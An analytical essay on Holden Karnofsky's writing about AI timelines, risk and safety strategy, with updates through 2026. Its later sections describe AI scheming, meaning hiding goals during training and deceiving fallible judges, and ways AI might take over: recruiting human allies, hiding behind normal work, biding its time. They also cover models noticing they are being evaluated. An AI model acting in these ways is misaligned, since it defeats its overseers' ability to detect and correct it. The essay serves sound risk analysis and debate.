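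An earlier failed forecast also supported Yudkowsky's criticism. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and predicted human-level AI for 2010. Yudkowsky cited "Platt's Law", the half-joking rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, and noted that Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050. Cotra had allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computation needed would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because researchers would find a different route that needed less computation rather than follow hers faster.

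Karnofsky had already conceded much of this. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that transformative AI almost certainly would not come from the brute-force training whose cost Cotra had estimated. He used her work to set limits on the timeline, reasoning that once even an absurdly wasteful method is affordable, someone will probably have built transformative AI with that method or a better one. He then said which probabilities from other people he could take seriously.

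| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| 2017 survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Karnofsky's forecast | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |
| Range Karnofsky found defensible | 10–50% | 25–75% | 33–90% |

In a reply to Yudkowsky, he added that his own median was forty years away, not thirty. He also said that Moravec's forecast looked impressive compared with the usual assumption that nothing of the kind would happen.

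The argument about limits works well against people who think AI is centuries away, but badly against people who expect it soon. Karnofsky said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. However, the resources an inefficient method would need can't show that a more efficient one won't come first. He admitted this to Yudkowsky, writing that the report gave people no reason to abandon short timelines they held on other grounds.

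Yudkowsky himself wrongly suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. In a later discussion he started about Open Philanthropy's record, one commenter doubted that Cotra's dates had held up worse than Yudkowsky's. In 2017, Yudkowsky had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030, but just after ChatGPT appeared, he guessed that scaling it would not be enough for human-level AI.

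A related dispute concerned whether anyone can forecast decades ahead. In "The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine" (2022), Karnofsky discussed a study he had commissioned of old predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He concluded that they had done well enough to undercut the claim that long-range forecasting is hopeless. The programmer Dan Luu disagreed later that year in "Futurist prediction methods and accuracy". Most of the well-known futurists he graded were right no more than about one time in ten. He found that the worst of them applied one big idea to every subject and rarely examined their past errors, while the better ones knew a particular field in detail. Luu's evidence is a good reason to distrust sweeping visions of the future, but it counts less against Cotra, who wrote down each assumption so that others could check it, as they later did.

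### The score in December 2026

Nobody has built PASTA, and the earliest of Karnofsky's dates is still ten years away, but the inputs to his forecast can already be tested. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with real data from 2020 to 2025. She was nearly right about spending and the price of chips, but she badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient. Overall, effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6.

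Cotra had warned that this was the input she had researched least. Her main source found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate than that, because progress on a narrow benchmark might be unusually fast. Researchers later found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones. When John Crox put the real figures into a later version of the model in 2025, it gave a date of 2030.

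GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, and the central requirement in Cotra's report was around twelve orders of magnitude higher, at 10^35. We can estimate very roughly how much of that distance AI has covered. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Ho and colleagues, in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, which compounds to about 47,000 times over six years. At that rate, 10^26 operations in 2026 would achieve as much as about 5 × 10^30 in 2020.

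By this calculation, AI has covered nearly eight of the twelve orders of magnitude, leaving a gap of about 20,000 times. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, it would close that gap in a little over four years, around the start of 2031. The result is very sensitive to the efficiency estimate. If algorithms had improved only threefold a year, the remaining gap would be 64 times larger.

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in what models can do. The rough calculation is consistent with this, giving a gain of about 47,000 times from algorithms since 2020 and at most about 1,000 times from bigger training runs. This supports Yudkowsky's view that knowledge was the important variable, although Cotra's model accounts for this reasonably well with the number corrected.

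What current models can do already makes 10^35 look too high. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (May 2026). A counterexample found with the AI model Fable then showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions, as Terence Tao explained in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during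 a wave of AI results, which is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Karnofsky suggested in 2021 that if models turned out to be more capable than animals with brains of similar size, Cotra was probably overestimating how large a model would have to be to automate science, and it now seems likely that she was.

Forecasters have accordingly moved their dates earlier. Cotra changed her median to 2040 in 2022, while Cold Takes still gives Karnofsky's 2021 odds. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies had generally been slightly too optimistic.

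The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has gone furthest. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates barely changed in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new methods. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It defines this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones.

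They changed their minds after METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. The 1.9 estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. The public report leaves out the evidence that growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

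This is suggestive but thin support for a forecast of 2027. It concerns one company and relies mostly on tests with clear right answers, and the 80% is a guess. The same forecasters have also expected progress to be faster than it was. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their "AI 2027" scenario, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. Even so, a forecast of the early 2030s now looks quite ordinary, and the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is probably well above 50%, outside the range Karnofsky was willing to defend.

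Some of PASTA already exists. AI can prove important theorems, write most of the code at leading AI companies, and often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. A computer can check the results of these tasks quickly, so they suit the trial-and-error training that Karnofsky described. AI can do part of the work of AI research, but companies still need people to choose which questions to pursue and to judge results that no test can score. The experimental sciences are further behind, because people still build most of the equipment and run most of the experiments and clinical trials. Some steps, such as growing cell cultures, would still take time even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027.

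## What the blog said about AI risk and how to reduce it

Whether PASTA would be good or bad for people depends on what the AI systems are trying to do. Six days after finishing the series, Karnofsky published a guest post on this problem by Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors report he had relied on for his forecast. Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, asks the reader to imagine being an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no résumés or references. Some applicants are "saints", who want to help. Others are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run, or "schemers", who want the company for themselves. A work trial won't tell them apart, because all three have reasons to do well.

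People who train AI are in a similar position, since they mostly judge a model by its behaviour, and it can score well without learning what they intended. Cotra gives the example of a network that sees many red objects of the same shape, all labelled "thneebs". A person would assume the shape makes something a thneeb, but a network will probably go by the colour. Both rules fit every example, so training doesn't correct the mistake.

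She then describes how a schemer might arise in a model that designs drugs. Early in training, learning more physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model comes to pursue that knowledge for its own sake. Later it learns enough about the world to work out that it is in training and that its trainers would change its goal if they noticed it, so it behaves exactly as a saint would until nobody can correct it.

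Cotra also gives the optimists' arguments that advanced AI may have no long-term goals, that honesty may be the easiest rule for training to find, and that people could reward some models for reporting on others. Optimists also expect people to get plenty of practice on milder versions of the problem. Pessimists think there may be only a couple of years between the first real schemers and models powerful enough to decide humanity's future.

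### Why AI might want to win, and whether it could

Karnofsky made his own version of the argument in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*. He says an AI can "aim" for something without feelings, as a chess computer does when it picks moves that lead to checkmate. He imagines asking an AI in training about one of his own blog posts, on the treatment of women before agriculture. If the post is wrong and the AI corrects him, he may get defensive and mark the answer as bad. An AI that learns to say what its judge will believe therefore scores as well as a truthful one when the judge is right, and better when the judge is wrong. If a panel of auditors were added, the AI would still be rewarded for deceiving the auditors.

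The rest of the argument is that almost any ambitious aim is easier to achieve if nobody can switch the AI off, and easier still if it controls the world. Karnofsky was right to find this step less convincing than the others. Training can reward deception whenever the judges are fallible and the model is capable enough to notice, but a drive to take over also requires the model to acquire open-ended aims, which depends much more on what people train it to do. He still concluded that disaster is likely if companies race ahead with current methods and take no specific precautions.

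In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky put motives aside and asked whether AI systems could defeat humanity if they tried. He thought sheer numbers might be enough, without the extraordinary weapons or powers of persuasion that earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence having. Using Cotra's framework, he supposed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 operations and running it would take 10^14 operations a second. The same amount of computation used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds (10^30 ÷ 10^14), or about 300 million years, or run 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more computers.

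The estimate is much lower if training takes less computation than Cotra expected. For a model that took 10^26 operations to train, about the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, the same division gives roughly 32,000 copies for a year, about as many as the staff of a large company and too few to rival humanity. The true figure is higher, because current models probably take less computation to run than Karnofsky assumed and companies own far more hardware than one training run uses. But it then depends on how much hardware companies devote to running AI, which is hard to infer from the computation used in training.

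Karnofsky argued that people might not be able to stop AI systems by unplugging the servers, because the systems could recruit human allies with threats or promises, have them rent servers elsewhere, or hide what they were doing behind an appearance of normal work. He did not think having many competing AI systems would help if they all cooperated against people. One reader on the EA Forum doubted that companies could find useful work for hundreds of millions of new workers within a year, but thought a takeover was plausible without them.

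By July 2025, when he recorded 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky thought that AI systems at different companies might have trouble coordinating. He also suggested that a hostile AI's best strategy might be to do nothing, because if it were helpful and honest for long enough, people would choose to put it in charge of more and more.

### Why passing a test may not mean much

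An AI that behaves well for strategic reasons is very hard to test. Carmakers can crash a car to learn roughly what would happen on the road, but in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky gave four reasons why tests of AI may be less informative.

He named the "Lance Armstrong problem" after the cyclist who won seven Tours de France while hiding his doping. If researchers retrain an AI and then catch it deceiving them less often, it may have become more honest or just better at avoiding detection. The "King Lear problem" is that an AI that behaves well under supervision may stop doing so when it gains power, and nobody can safely test this by giving it a real chance to take over. The "lab mice problem" was that the AI systems of 2022 were too weak to show the behaviour that worried him, so studying them was like studying human medicine using only mice. The "first contact problem" is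 that AI far beyond human ability might defeat safety methods in ways people can't anticipate.

The King Lear problem is worse if an AI can tell when it is being tested, and models now often suspect that they are. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor", reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not prove that the model would behave worse elsewhere, but good test results are less reassuring when a model suspects it is being tested.

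The lab mice problem has eased, as Karnofsky predicted. In 2022 he wanted researchers to deliberately train AI systems to deceive, so they could study deception while it was still fairly harmless. By 2025 such systems existed, and he told Wiblin that much of the work on AI safety had become practical, with clear goals and results.

### From two frames to a playbook

Karnofsky offered few remedies in the original series. In its second-to-last post, "How to Make the Best of the Most Important Century?", he contrasted two ways of seeing the problem. Under the "caution" frame, the main danger is that people rush to build something they can't control, so they should cooperate and slow down. Under the "competition" frame, what matters most is who builds it, so the right people should hurry. Helping a careful company build AI faster could therefore be very bad under the first frame and very good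 under the second.

He expected people to overrate competition, because beating a villain is more exciting than avoiding a shared disaster. For the time being, he recommended work that looked "robustly helpful" under both frames, such as research on alignment and strategy, and efforts to make governments and societies more humane. He ended the series with "Call to Vigilance", in which he asked readers to prepare to act well later.

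In 2022 Karnofsky tried to be more specific by "nearcasting", or answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives soon, in a world much like today's. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) imagines an AI company called Magma that is about to build such a system and has to decide how to make it safe. The choices are awkward even in a hypothetical case. For example, *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a response to the post, points out that Magma might want its AI to be honest with its supervisors but able to lie to hostile AI systems. Nearcasting was partly a way to make the problem easier to think about, but many forecasts now put transformative AI within the next few years, so it has become close to ordinary planning.

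The blog version of this work is *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, in which Karnofsky described three ways that things might turn out well:

- Researchers might learn to read an AI's "digital brain" and see whether it is deceiving them. He put the chance of basic success at about 50% if transformative AI was less than a decade away. He worried that training against what the readings showed might produce AI systems that only looked safe inside.
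- Companies might build limited AI, such as systems that imitate a particular person's work or plan only a few hours ahead, and use it for safety research. He expected unlimited systems to be more powerful eventually, so companies would have to resist building them too soon.
- AI systems might check one another. Some could earn rewards for finding security holes or exposing misleading answers, although they might also collude, or argue in terms that no human judge could follow.

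He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

Karnofsky (2022) argued in *Racing through a minefield* that even a company that knew how to build safe AI would face what he called the deployment problem. He compared AI companies to racers in a minefield where a single mine could kill everyone. A careful company that moves too fast may cause the disaster itself, but if it moves too slowly, a careless one may overtake it. Even if safe AI took only 10% more effort than dangerous AI, someone might skip the extra work. Karnofsky hoped that careful companies and governments could stay far enough ahead to stop the others, partly with help from safe AI.

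His 2023 post "A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction" reduced this to four lines of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and security against theft. He called it a playbook because he thought each line would help somewhat even if the others went badly. A careful company, for example, could pay for safety research, show others which precautions were practical, and use a lead of several months to have its AI work on safety. He considered the company the riskiest of the four, because a company can always argue that it has to move fast now to do good later.

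In other posts from early 2023, Karnofsky advised AI companies to invest in alignment and security, avoid hype, and set up governance that could put safety before profit. He wanted governments to build expertise before taking major steps, because hasty intervention could speed up the race. He told job seekers that AI safety needed people in security, policy and operations as well as research, and that they should give a lot of weight to what they were good at.

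### Can people muddle through?

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that humanity's chances of survival were so close to zero that people should aim to help it "die with dignity". Karnofsky's March 2023 reply, "Success Without Dignity", put the chance of avoiding a takeover at more than 10% even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and had no surprising insights. He argued that a model that has read a vast amount of human writing may already have a good idea of what its supervisor wants, and that a little further training might be enough to make it act on that. If the first human-level systems were safe for any reason, people could use them to make later ones safe. He thought most successful projects look like "dumpster fires" up close, and he compared flawed safety measures to a bed net with holes, which is still better than no net.

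This hope rested partly on how companies trained models at the time, with a lot of text and very little trial and error on long tasks. Karnofsky guessed that this would change for the worse, and it has. Companies now use far more trial-and-error training to make models good at long tasks, which weakens this reason for optimism.

The best-developed objection came from Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. After reading a draft of the post on measuring safety, Soares thought it left out a central difficulty. He published his notes as *Truth and Advantage*, and Karnofsky summarised their later exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. Soares believed there were deep reasons why training an AI to do important original research would be dangerous. Such research involves getting stuck and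 finding ways around obstacles. He thought an AI that became good at this in general would tend to treat human control as another obstacle, while its willingness to accept correction might be shallow.

Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely than Soares did. Soares seemed to think that progress in research depends mainly on noticing that a way of thinking is wrong and dropping it, while one commenter thought it depends more on finding the parts that are right. If the commenter is correct, AI might do a lot of useful research without acquiring the habit Soares feared.

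AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics without trying to take over the world, which is some evidence against Soares. The evidence is limited because a computer can check a proof, while safety research often requires people to rethink what they are looking for. An AI waiting for a better chance to take over would also have behaved well so far. Karnofsky's objection to certainty is more convincing than his specific reasons for hope. He said that with much more thought he might become about 70% confident in Soares's view, but he saw no grounds for being certain of it.

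He has become more hopeful since then, although he told 80,000 Hours that humanity's handling of AI deserved close to zero out of ten. He put the odds of a good outcome at roughly 50/50 even if people remain reckless. He thought the first human-level systems might be misaligned in some ways without all seeking power, and that they could do millions of years' worth of human safety work in a few months.

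### The promise to pause

Companies took up standards more visibly than any other part of the playbook. Karnofsky had imagined a few leading companies promising not to release or greatly expand dangerous models until they could show the models were safe. Others would follow to protect their reputations, and governments would eventually copy the rules.

In an October 2023 forum post called "We're Not Ready", he applied this idea to the debate about pausing AI. He would have preferred a worldwide pause, but he did not think enough people shared his fears to bring one about. He was unsure whether a partial pause would help. A responsible scaling policy requires less, because a company can continue until its tests find specified dangers, and then has to stop only if it lacks adequate safeguards against them. People who think those dangers are far away can agree to this, since they don't expect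 it to restrict them soon.

Anthropic had published such a policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. Karnofsky, who by then worked mainly on the policy, publicly defended the change.

He had given much of the reasoning to Wiblin seven months earlier. Karnofsky thought several of the main competitors in the AI race didn't want to slow down at all, so he disagreed with the many people who describe the race as a coordination problem, in which every company would slow down if the others did. He thought these competitors would be delighted if Anthropic stopped, and would find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, he expected progress to slow only slightly.

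This is a serious argument against stopping alone, but it could have been made just as well in 2023. The playbook lists the risk that standards would hold back careful companies and let careless ones overtake them. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky had also suggested that once a company promised not to build dangerous systems, people inside it would find it hard to build them, but Anthropic proved him wrong. He was more realistic in the playbook, where he acknowledged that a company could abandon an early voluntary standard with no penalty beyond having to disclose the decision.

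Aysja Johnson, a critic of Anthropic on LessWrong, wrote a reply to Karnofsky's defence, and a MIRI employee accused the company of lying to the public about the policy being binding. The charge of lying requires evidence of what Anthropic's leaders intended when they made the promise. The simpler complaint is that outsiders needed the promise most when competition made it difficult to keep, and this is hard to answer.

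In November 2026 the dispute spread beyond the forums. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers also cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026). By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

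Six days later, Anthropic slowed down although no rule required it to. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Dario Amodei (November 2026) announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'", the AI Futures Project (December 2026) estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. That estimate supports Karnofsky's view that one company can do little by pausing alone.

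Karnofsky does not think company promises are enough. He told Wiblin that he saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy that binds everyone. In the meantime, he wants campaigners to push for cheap improvements, as Open Philanthropy's grantees did when they persuaded food companies to promise cage-free eggs. He estimated that companies had kept perhaps half of those promises, or somewhat more. That was a great success for hens, because each kept promise helps some of them, but it is a worrying precedent for AI, where one company breaking its promise could endanger everyone.
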